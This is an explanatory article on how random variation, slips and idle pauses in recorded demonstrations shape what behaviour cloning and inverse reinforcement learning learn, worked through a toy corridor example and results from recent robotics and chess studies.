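# Noise and waiting in demonstrations: how they change what imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning learn

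## What a demonstration records and what is learned from it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from recordings of a person or another program doing a task. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person or program recorded is the demonstrator. A demonstrator might be someone steering a robot arm with a joystick or a taxi driver whose GPS unit logs every trip. One family of methods, behaviour cloning, copies the demonstrator's actions. Another, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for a reward function that would explain the actions and so represent the goal behind them. A planning program can then pursue that goal in its own way.

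Demonstrators pause, fumble and do the same task differently on different days. Instruments make measurement errors, and researchers sometimes disturb the actions on purpose. Any method that copies or explains behaviour treats this variation in some way, even if its designers didn't consider it.

### The corridor

Suppose a demonstrator moves through a row of five cells with an exit after the fifth. In each cell, the demonstrator can "go", which moves it to the next cell or, from cell 5, out through the exit, or "wait", which leaves it where it is. At every time step, it waits with probability w and otherwise goes. A recording of its cells and actions might read: 1 go, 2 go, 3 wait, 3 go, 4 go, 5 go. The "wait" in cell 3 is an idle step, a recorded time step in which the demonstrator does nothing.

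The corridor is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) define such a process by a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, a starting distribution, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon, which caps the number of steps. An episode is one run from the start to the exit or the horizon. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t (counting from zero), and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

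With w = 0.2, the demonstrator spends an average of 1/(1 − w) = 1.25 steps in each cell and 6.25 steps in the corridor, against 5 for someone who never waits. Whether the extra time lowers the expected return depends on the reward and the discount factor. Suppose that leaving gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. With γ = 1 and no time limit, the demonstrator who waits has the same expected return as one who never waits. With γ = 0.9, the return from cell 1 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, without waiting, and about 0.580 on average when the demonstrator waits a fifth of the time. The same behaviour is therefore optimal with γ = 1 and suboptimal with γ = 0.9, and the recording contains neither the reward nor the discount factor.

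A policy in this sense depends only on the current state, which simplifies how people act. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a human operator's next action may also depend on the control device, past actions and how the episode has gone so far.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a set of labelled examples, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the aim as doing about as well as the demonstrator, who may follow any policy and need not be good at the task.

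Two training losses are usual. The log loss suits a clone that outputs probabilities. Over n recorded pairs it is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where θ stands for the clone's adjustable parameters. The loss is low when the clone gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. As Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write it, minimising this loss on ample data amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the clone's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visited. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and it is zero only when they agree.

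The squared error suits actions that are numbers, such as a speed or a joint velocity. The clone outputs a single action f(s), and the loss is the average of (aᵢ − f(sᵢ))². Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the log loss if actions follow a normal distribution around f(s) with a fixed standard deviation σ, because the negative log probability of an action is then (a − f(s))²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Training with squared error therefore fits the clone as if the demonstrator's actions fell symmetrically around one right action for each state, with the same spread in every state.

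In IRL, the learned objective is the recovered reward. A clone contains no explicit reward, so its "learned objective" is the behaviour that its training makes most likely.

Both losses measure the clone's error in the demonstrator's states, but the clone will not stay in those states. A small error puts it in a slightly different state, its next action starts from there, and after enough steps it may reach a state that no demonstration covered. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learned policy reaches. The shift is mild in the corridor because the demonstrations cover every cell. A clone that waits in cell 3 half the time, where the demonstrator waited a fifth of the time, spends an average of 2 steps there instead of 1.25. There are far more unfamiliar states on a road or a workbench.

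In the classical worst-case argument, a clone that errs with probability ε per step makes about εH errors in an episode of H steps, and each error can reduce the reward for up to H steps, so the total lost reward can grow with H². Foster and colleagues prove that training with the log loss reduces this to linear growth when the demonstrator is deterministic and the same policy is used at every time step. They also show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when the demonstrator randomises.

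### Inferring the reward

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the inverse problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Their key difficulty was that too many reward functions fit the same behavior. Someone who always goes is optimal if the reward for exiting is 1 or 100, if every step has a reward of −1, or if all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as widely as possible.

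That definition depends heavily on the word "optimal". A demonstrator who waits a fifth of the time can be optimal only if waiting and going are exactly equally good, which leaves no margin to widen.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) set a weaker goal, which is to match the demonstrator's return without necessarily recovering the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = θ · f(s, a), where θ now holds the unknown weights. The feature counts are the expected totals of each feature over an episode. Because the return is linear in these counts, a learner whose counts match the demonstrator's earns the same return whatever the true weights are.

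Matching feature counts does not determine the behaviour, though. If the two features in the corridor are idle steps and exits, the demonstrator's counts without discounting are 1.25 and 1. A policy that idles with probability 5/9 at each step in cell 1 and never idles in cells 2 to 5 has the same counts.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke such ties by choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the counts, the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference beyond the matching. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

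P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e. In the corridor, all paths with the same number of idle steps come out equally likely wherever those steps fall. A constant waiting probability produces exactly that pattern; the policy that does all its waiting in cell 1 does not.

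Where outcomes are uncertain, a model must not let the demonstrator's choices depend on luck that has yet to happen. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore maximise the uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator knew at that moment. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, the solution obeys the soft Bellman equations:

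Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in s, and E averages over the next state s′. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the middle line with an ordinary maximum would make the recursion yield the optimal policy. The learner alternates between solving these equations for the current weights and moving the weights a small step in the direction of the difference between the demonstrator's feature counts and the model's.

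A simpler model of an imperfect demonstrator puts the randomness on top of ordinary optimal values. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally ever after. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses with probability

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)).

Choices are uniformly random when the rationality parameter β (beta) is 0, and they approach optimal as β grows without limit. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the value by β instead, so their β is the inverse of the one used here.

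The Boltzmann-rational model and the maximum entropy model can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model splits the probability equally at each junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

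Stopping also affects the predicted probability of waiting. In cell 5, with an exit worth 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, going is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator waits 47.5 per cent of the time. With no time limit, the soft equations reduce to V = log(e + exp(0.9V)), which gives V ≈ 2.51 and a waiting probability of about 78 per cent. This probability is higher because the soft value includes a bonus for random choice, and a demonstrator who has left the corridor has no more choices to make.

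Both formulas also assume a particular pattern of mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator waits 20 per cent of the time in cell 5 if β is about 13.9. With the same β, it waits about 29 per cent of the time in cell 1, where discounting makes the difference in value between the two actions smaller. Under this reward, therefore, no value of β fits a demonstrator who waits 20 per cent of the time in every cell.

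### Where the randomness comes from

So far, the probability w has covered all sources of variation in a recording. At least six processes can cause this variation, and they differ in whether the demonstrator intended it.

| Source | What happens in the corridor | Did the demonstrator intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied choice among good actions | Going now and going later pay the same, and the demonstrator does either | Yes |
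| Slip in execution | The demonstrator means to go and presses "wait" | No |
| Pause | The demonstrator stops to think, lets someone pass, or drifts off | Sometimes |
| Recording error | The demonstrator goes and the log shows "wait" | No |
| Chance in the environment | The demonstrator goes and the door sticks | The action yes, the outcome no |
| Injected noise | Software turns a "go" into a "wait" | No, but the experimenter did |

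When several people contribute demonstrations, their choices often vary. Mandlekar and colleagues note that operators differ in strategy as well as skill, so two recordings can show different actions in the same state without either being wrong.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) models slips by writing the recorded action as a = a* + error, where a* is the action the person meant to show. It attributes these errors to inattention, hard physical tasks, and control interfaces that lag or map awkwardly onto the robot. The learner does not know the distribution of the error, which may change from state to state.

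Pauses are often flaws in a demonstration, and Belkhale and colleagues list them among the flaws that occur naturally, but a pause can also be part of doing the task properly. One person may stop at a doorway to let someone through, while another stops because they have forgotten what to do next. The log shows the same idle steps for both, so the two pauses can't be told apart if the state leaves out the other pedestrian.

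A recording error, unlike a slip, doesn't change what happens. A demonstrator who slips in cell 3 stays in cell 3. If a "go" in cell 3 is misrecorded as "wait", the record shows 3 wait, 4 go, which is impossible in the corridor, so a learner that knows how the corridor works can detect the error. Real sensor errors are seldom this easy to detect. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that they rarely have a single mechanism, and it separates unbiased errors, which average out, from biased ones, which shift every reading the same way.

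Chance in the environment instead appears in the log as "go" in cell 3 followed by cell 3 again. Arora and Doshi stress that if the demonstrator's motors are unreliable, the learner's transition probabilities have to include that unreliability, since otherwise the learner will adjust the inferred reward to account for it. The reward can also vary by chance. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a robot handling fragile objects, where the same action in the same state may turn out well or badly.

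Injected noise is a random disturbance that an experimenter deliberately adds to the actions of a demonstrator or a policy. It is the only entry in the table whose size is known. The experimenter can also store each state with either the action the demonstrator chose or the disturbed action that took effect, and these two options produce very different training data.

Any of these disturbances may last for one step or many. Time-correlated noise persists over several steps, so it affects both the state and the next action. A lagging joystick or a tired operator produces it.

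### Why the record cannot settle the matter

Knowing the corridor's mechanics lets us sort out some of the six, but it doesn't help with the most common entry, "wait" in cell 3 followed by cell 3 again. A choice, a slip, a pause or injected noise would each produce that same entry.

Suppose the demonstrator intends to wait with probability u, and that a slip swaps the intended action for the other one with probability e. The log then shows waiting with probability

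w = u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e.

A recorded waiting rate of 0.2 fits a demonstrator who never means to wait but slips a fifth of the time (u = 0, e = 0.2), and one who never slips and means every wait (u = 0.2, e = 0). It also fits a whole curve of other pairs, such as u = 0.1 with e = 0.125. A million more episodes would estimate w more precisely but would not favour any of these pairs. The difference matters because a robot should always go if the first pair is correct, but wait a fifth of the time if the second is.

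Sagheb and Losey distinguish three policies: the ideal one the person wants to convey, the imperfect one the person follows, and the one the robot learns. The robot should match the ideal policy, but every recorded action comes from the imperfect one. To treat any part of the record as noise, a learner needs a model of how the demonstrator's intentions turn into recorded actions, and that model must come from outside the record. The general proofs of this are stronger than the corridor arithmetic and cover rewards as well as policies.

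Every method above already contains such a model. Plain behaviour cloning with the log loss treats all variation as intended, Ng and Russell's definition allows no mistakes, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes but makes those that lose a lot of reward rare. Sagheb and Losey's method assumes that the intended action lies within a fixed distance of the recorded one and that the intended policy is simple. They recommend a small distance for experts and a larger one for novices, so whoever sets it must already know something about the demonstrators' skill.

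## Random variation in the demonstrator and what a clone copies

If the demonstrator in the corridor waits with probability w in every cell, a clone trained with the log loss on a long enough recording also assigns waiting probability w, even if some of those waits were mistakes. The clone's behavior then depends on how its programmer uses those probabilities to choose actions.

### Sampling, most likely action and average

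A sampling clone draws each action at random from its learned probabilities. With w = 0.1, it spends an average of 1/0.9 = 1.11 steps in each cell, as the demonstrator did. A most-likely-action clone always takes the action with the highest probability (called greedy decoding in language models), so with w = 0.1 it never waits.

Training on squared error produces an averaging clone. If each action is a speed, with 1 cell per step for "go" and 0 for "wait", the average loss of a clone with speed f is (1 − w)(1 − f)² + wf², which is lowest at f = 1 − w. With w = 0.1, the clone moves forward at 0.9 cells per step and never stops. The demonstrator never moved at that speed, but this does no harm in a corridor. The table gives the average number of steps each clone takes to leave, treating the averaging clone's position as continuous.

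| Waiting probability w | Sampling clone | Most-likely-action clone | Averaging clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.56 | 5 | 5.56 |
| 0.4 | 8.33 | 5 | 8.33 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 | never leaves | 12.5 |

The most-likely-action clone removes all the noise as long as w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, it waits in cell 1 forever, even though the demonstrator always eventually left. In real recordings, long pauses can raise the share of idle steps above 0.5.

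A setting called the temperature, τ, produces clones between the first two. The clone raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 it samples from the probabilities it learned, and as τ approaches 0 it chooses the most likely action almost every time. With w = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, it waits about 1.2 per cent of the time.

Choosing a clone's decoding rule means assuming whether the demonstrator's waits were slips or intended. Always taking the most likely action is appropriate if they were slips, and sampling is appropriate if the demonstrator meant to wait.

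### When the average is a bad action

Suppose a driver meets an obstacle in the middle of the road and passes it on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, with steering recorded as −1 for left and +1 for right. A clone that steers straight ahead has an average squared error of 1, and one that always steers left has an average of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A clone trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to drive into the obstacle, and more data only brings its steering closer to 0. If the driver goes right 70 per cent of the time, the clone steers at 0.4, which may still not be enough to miss the obstacle.

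A clone that samples its actions passes on each side as often as the driver did, while one that picks the most likely action always takes the more common side. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, both clones need an output that can represent two separate peaks. One solution is to divide the steering range into bins and train with the log loss on the bin labels. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the rounding error from the bins doesn't shrink with more data, but grows only polynomially with the length of the episode if the system is stable and the policy is smooth. Another solution is to output a mixture of several normal distributions. In a task where a robot had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right, *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) reports far fewer failures from averaging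 the two directions with a mixture output than without one.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested clones on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. Each clone saw one picture at the start and committed to a 60-step path. The squared-error clone followed the invalid average path and never succeeded. It also scored 0 per cent on a surgical robot that had learned two ways to grasp tissue. A clone that used only one of them succeeded 85 per cent of the time, so a clone can do the job without copying all the variety. But on the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, clones that produced nearly every route succeeded only 37 to 52 per cent of the time, because many of their paths fell between routes.

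Listing the alternatives beforehand also helps. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute candidate routes from the local geometry and train a policy to choose one, given the goal and its own previous choice. The policy succeeded in over 95 per cent of simulated test cases. Four other methods that learned from the same kind of fixed recordings reached at most 43 per cent in cases like the training data and 20 per cent in new ones. A rule that used the candidate routes without any learning reached 79 and 67 per cent respectively, which suggests that much of the gain came from having the list.

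Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that averaging matters less often in practice than robotics researchers had assumed. They compared squared-error clones with clones that sample from a learned distribution on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The sampling clones were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. They also took a sampling clone and replaced each action with the mean of 64 samples. Success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent at pushing a T-shaped block and from 80 to 76 per cent at hanging a tool. Averaging two good actions with a bad one in between should have made success collapse.

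Datres and colleagues found the likely reason when they estimated the number of distinct options per state in the recordings. It was close to 1 in most of the standard simulated benchmarks, and the highest figure was 1.23. The obstacle problem is therefore rare in those benchmarks, and good scores there are weak evidence that a squared-error clone will cope with states that have several distinct options.

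### Why a random demonstrator takes more demonstrations to copy

With a limited recording, the clone must estimate the demonstrator's probabilities, and randomness makes that harder. Foster and colleagues measure the clone's error over whole episodes by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over episodes, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(episode) − √Q(episode))²,

with the sum running over all possible episodes. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no episode in common. Let Π be a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. If the clone is the candidate with the lowest log loss on n episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

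D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.02. It applies to both random and deterministic demonstrators and doesn't depend on episode length. The target is the demonstrator as recorded, so a small distance means the clone has copied the noise well.

Randomness in the demonstrator weakens the guarantee when this distance is converted into lost reward. Let R be the largest possible total reward in an episode. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that the clone loses at most 4R·D², which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a random one, the leading term of their bound is √(6σ²D²), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting that term to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for the deterministic bound.

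A single decision shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the demonstrator always goes and another policy waits 1 per cent of the time. The squared distance between them is about 0.01. If the demonstrator instead waits 50 per cent of the time and the other policy 51 per cent, the gap is still one percentage point, but the squared distance is only about 0.0001. The number of observations needed to tell two policies apart is on the order of one over the squared distance, so the first case takes hundreds and the second tens of thousands.

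The factor σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices matter. It is the expected squared difference between the value of the state and the value of the chosen action, summed over the steps of the episode, where both values assume that the demonstrator carries on as usual. If leaving the corridor earns a reward of 1, with no discounting and no time limit, these differences are all zero and the slow term vanishes, however often the demonstrator waits. If every step instead earns a reward of −1, waiting is worse than going by 1/(1 − w), and σ² is 5w/(1 − w)², which is 0.62 for w = 0.1 and 18.75 for w = 0.6. Copying random variation therefore takes more demonstrations when the actions differ in value than when they are equally good.

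No method removes the slow term in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. For any learner, even one that can query the demonstrator during training, there is a version of this problem where the loss is at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least one eighth.

An earlier result seems to contradict this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with few enough states to list in a table, and a clone that chooses actions at their recorded frequencies in every state it has seen. The paper proves that the clone's expected loss is at most about |S|H² log(N)/N, where |S| is the number of states, H the length of an episode and N the number of demonstrations. This bound holds however random the demonstrator is, and it shrinks almost as fast as 1/N.

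Distinguishing the expected loss over many training runs from the loss of a single clone resolves the conflict. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) has an example in which one choice at the start determines whether the reward is +1 or −1 at every later step. The demonstrator makes the good choice with probability 0.9, and a clone has learned to make it with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's return is 7.2 and the clone's is 6.3. An error of 0.05 is typical after 36 demonstrations, but an error in either direction is about equally likely, and a clone that learned 0.95 would have a return of 8.1. Over many training runs, these gains and losses cancel, and the remaining expected loss comes from states missing from the recordings and shrinks quickly. A single clone's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Foster and colleagues think that the cancellation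 depends on the small table and is unlikely to carry over to general classes of policies.

Two recent papers get faster rates by measuring a different error. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies adversarial imitation, in which a program learns a reward that separates the demonstrator from the clone while the clone tries to close the gap. It adds one penalty on large rewards and another on straying from a reference policy. The error on this penalised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/N even for random demonstrators, but the clone also has to practise in the environment. The paper notes that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) obtains a 1/N rate for a Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole episodes. That divergence resembles the squared Hellinger distance, so converting the bound to reward generally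 means taking a square root, which gives the slower 1/√N rate again. Neither result contradicts the lower bound for ordinary imitation.

### Outvoting the demonstrators' mistakes

A clone can also do better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first describes a case where it can't outperform the best of them. Several demonstrators act in the same situations and contribute equal shares of the data. With unlimited data, a clone that samples its actions learns the average of their policies. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the clone's expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

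This argument does not apply to the most-likely-action clone, which always plays the move its demonstrators chose most often. Suppose each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among six other moves. Each of those moves is then played 10 per cent of the time, so the clone always plays the best move. If the players instead share a misconception and all make the same mistake, that mistake accounts for 60 per cent of their moves. The clone then always makes it and does worse than every player it learned from.

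A majority vote over a single demonstrator's actions can remove its mistakes if they vary. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator acts optimally except for sometimes choosing uniformly at random, a clone with a low enough temperature outperforms it. Uniform noise adds the same probability to every action, so it can't change which action is most likely. In the corridor, such noise could never raise the waiting rate above one half.

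They tested the idea on chess, using about a billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate networks of 50 million parameters on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character of the written game record, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strength settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

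The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but did not surpass their teachers at a temperature of 1. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers at any temperature.

For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from a position by only 2.15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a few positions where the gain was more than 5 points. This fits with weak players making many reasonable moves and then losing through a blunder that another player would not have made.

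Zhang and colleagues explain the third network's result by arguing that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions that came up often enough to measure, the stronger group's moves were less varied. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because there were only three networks and the groups differ in more than the variety of their moves. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the effect removes errors and isn't evidence of new chess ideas.

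In the follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the experts' mistakes directly. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a mixture of true and false beliefs, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20 per cent.

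Real people often share their errors, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, and voting can't correct those. But a clone can still do better than its demonstrators if people speak mostly about what they know. Suppose one demonstrator is reliable in the kitchen and another in the workshop, and each appears mainly in recordings from their own room. Most of the data for each room then come from the better demonstrator there, so even a sampling clone can beat both. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because the demonstrators' shares of the data differ between rooms. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on many such specialists reached high accuracy although each specialist knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

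Voting is harder in tasks with many steps. The proofs in *Transcendence* assume unlimited data and demonstrators whose mistakes don't affect which situations come up. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Their demonstrator follows a clean policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution, and the clone has to match the clean policy. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings grows like (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. For η = 0.1, this factor is about 240 at 50 steps and about 46,000 at 100.

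Mistakes are a problem when a single one takes the demonstrator off the right path for good. With η = 0.1, only about one recording in 194 is free of mistakes for 50 steps, so the late part of the path hardly appears in the data. Mistakes do less harm in the corridor, because a mistaken wait leaves the demonstrator in the same cell and the recording goes on to cover the rest of the corridor.

The exponential growth disappears if the learner can query the noisy demonstrator. The clone acts, the demonstrator labels the states that the clone reaches, and the number of rounds needed grows no faster than H². If the learner doesn't know the noise, Sriraman and colleagues require a deterministic clean policy and η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The inequality guarantees that the right action stays the most likely one. If the noise always picks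 "wait", ρ is 1, so η must be below one half, the same threshold as in the corridor.

They tested this on a small language model trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. Its teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after the first error. The model learned nothing by cloning recordings, even after more than a million examples. Standard methods that query the teacher about the student's sampled answers also failed. The student reached perfect accuracy when it wrote out its most likely answer and the teacher labelled each step. This method needs a teacher who is available to label the student's answers, and many data sets consist of recordings whose demonstrators are no longer available.

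## Why clones of a demonstrator who pauses can freeze

A clone of a demonstrator who pauses can stop moving and stay stopped until someone ends the run. This has happened with robot arms, simulated cars and programs that play Minecraft. One long pause can be enough to trap a clone that always takes the most likely action, as in the corridor, because a recording contains one labelled example for every time step, including those in which nothing happens.

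### The arithmetic of a long pause

Suppose someone operating a robot arm looks at the table for 2.8 seconds before moving, and the recorder stores 30 frames a second. The recording begins with 84 nearly identical frames labelled "stay". The next frame looks the same but is labelled "go", because the arm starts moving then. A memoryless clone, which sees only the current frame, can't tell these 85 frames apart. It minimizes its log loss by choosing "go" with probability 1/85 whenever the arm is in the start pose.

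If nothing else in the scene moves, a clone that wrongly stays remains in the same state, so it gets the same picture and chooses its next action with the same probabilities. A wrong turn would at least give it a new picture to react to.

Even so, a clone that samples from these probabilities almost never freezes, so copying the pause accurately is not enough to cause freezing. Like the demonstrator, the clone waits 84 steps on average, and half the time it starts within 59 steps. In a 30-second run of 900 steps, the chance that it never starts is (84/85)^900, or about one in 42,000.

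One possible cause is the rule for choosing actions. A clone that always takes the most likely action never moves, because "stay" is 84 times as probable as "go". Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 squares those odds, making them 7,056 to 1, and in 88 per cent of 900-step runs the clone then never moves.

The training loss also matters when the action is a number. If "stay" is a speed of 0 and "go" a speed of 1, a clone trained on squared error outputs the mean, 1/85, and moves slowly out of the start pose. A clone trained on absolute error, the average of |a − f(s)|, outputs the median, which is 0 whenever more than half of the frames in that pose are idle.

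A small error in the learned probabilities can also freeze a clone. The average number of steps before it starts is one divided by its probability of starting at each step, so small errors have large effects when that probability is near zero. If the clone learns a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, it fails to start in 41 per cent of 900-step runs. An error of that size would hardly matter in most other states.

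Covariate shift makes such errors likely. The clone starts in a scene that doesn't exactly match any demonstration, perhaps because the lighting or object positions differ, and its probability of going depends on how the network generalises to that scene. Because the scene is motionless, the network receives the same unfamiliar image at all 900 steps and makes the same error each time. If the scene kept changing, the error would vary from step to step and might partly cancel.

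Many robot clones predict several future actions at once, called an action chunk, and execute some or all of them. Chunks make it easier to leave the start pose, because a chunk that begins late in the pause also includes the departure. If the clone executes the first K actions of each chunk, the arm sets off within those actions in chunks that begin at K of the 85 start-pose frames. A sampling clone therefore sets off with probability K/85 per chunk, and always sets off once K reaches 85.

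A chunk shorter than the pause protects less against freezing. With K = 50, 59 per cent of the chunks include the departure, but at a different moment in each. The other 41 per cent are identical and contain only "stay", so a clone that always executes the single most likely chunk would still never move.

### An arm that never starts

Cowling (2026) tested the effect of such a pause on a real robot in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations on a low-cost arm, each time putting a green ball in a basket and leaving two red balls on the table. Cowling trained four kinds of clone on sets of 12 to 200 of these demonstrations. Each clone had 30 seconds per attempt and took about 30 actions a second.

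Two of the clones, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from scratch. Diffusion Policy generates actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input. Their developers had already trained them on many other robot recordings.

The operator's demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 seconds of idling. Cowling counted an attempt as never started if no joint of the arm moved 60 degrees from its starting position. This threshold separated the attempts clearly, since no joint moved more than 47 degrees in those that never started, and at least one joint moved 108 degrees or more in each of the others. In the attempts that never started, the clones' commands also stayed near the starting position, so the motors were not at fault.

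The table compares the results with the chance that a clone would start moving if it sampled each chunk as often as it occurs in an 84-frame pause.

| Clone | Actions predicted / executed per chunk | Chance of setting off per chunk | Attempts that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 / 100 | 100% | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5 | 50 / 50 | 59% | 0 of 310 |
| SmolVLA | 50 / 50 | 59% | 94 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy | 48 / 24 | 28% | 106 of 110 |
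| Diffusion Policy, lead-in removed | 48 / 24 | no pause to copy | 15 of 150 |

After the first Diffusion Policy models failed to start, Cowling cut the lead-in, 17.4 per cent of all frames, from the same demonstrations and trained new models with the same settings. Failures to start fell from 106 of 110 attempts to 15 of 150, and nine of those 15 came from models trained on only 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150.

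Cowling cautions that the trimmed and untrimmed models ran on different days and did not use the same random seeds at every data size. A change in the equipment probably doesn't explain the difference between them, though, because an untrimmed model that Cowling retrained and tested alongside the trimmed ones failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts.

Cowling retrained two of the models trained on untrimmed recordings, using a setting that keeps a running average of the network's weights. The retrained models failed to start in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 27 of 30 for the original versions. Two models are too few to tell whether the averaging or chance made the difference.

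Lighting also affected whether the models started. Most tests took place in roughly half the light of the demonstrations. When Cowling ran five untrimmed Diffusion Policy models in bright light, they started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. The models and their training data were the same in both conditions, so the difference suggests covariate shift. SmolVLA improved much less, from 32 of 50 attempts in dim light to 36 of 50 in bright light.

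Diffusion Policy samples its actions, so its failures can't be explained by a rule of always choosing the most likely action. If it sampled actions at the frequencies in the recordings, it would have a 28 per cent chance of setting off in each chunk and would stay still for 30 seconds in only about one run in 200,000. Its actual failure rate implies a chance nearer 0.1 per cent per chunk, assuming the chance was the same in every run. It had therefore learned a much lower probability of moving from the start pose than the recordings showed.

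Cowling tentatively attributes this to the length of the chunks. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so in the first frames of most demonstrations, the entire sequence they must learn is "stay". ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so most of its training sequences from the start pose include the departure. ACT still seems to have copied some of the pause, since its median starting time rose from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200.

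π0.5 does not fit this explanation. It predicts and executes 50 actions, exactly as SmolVLA does, and it started every time. This was true of both ways in which Cowling fine-tuned it, including one that hardly ever completed the task.

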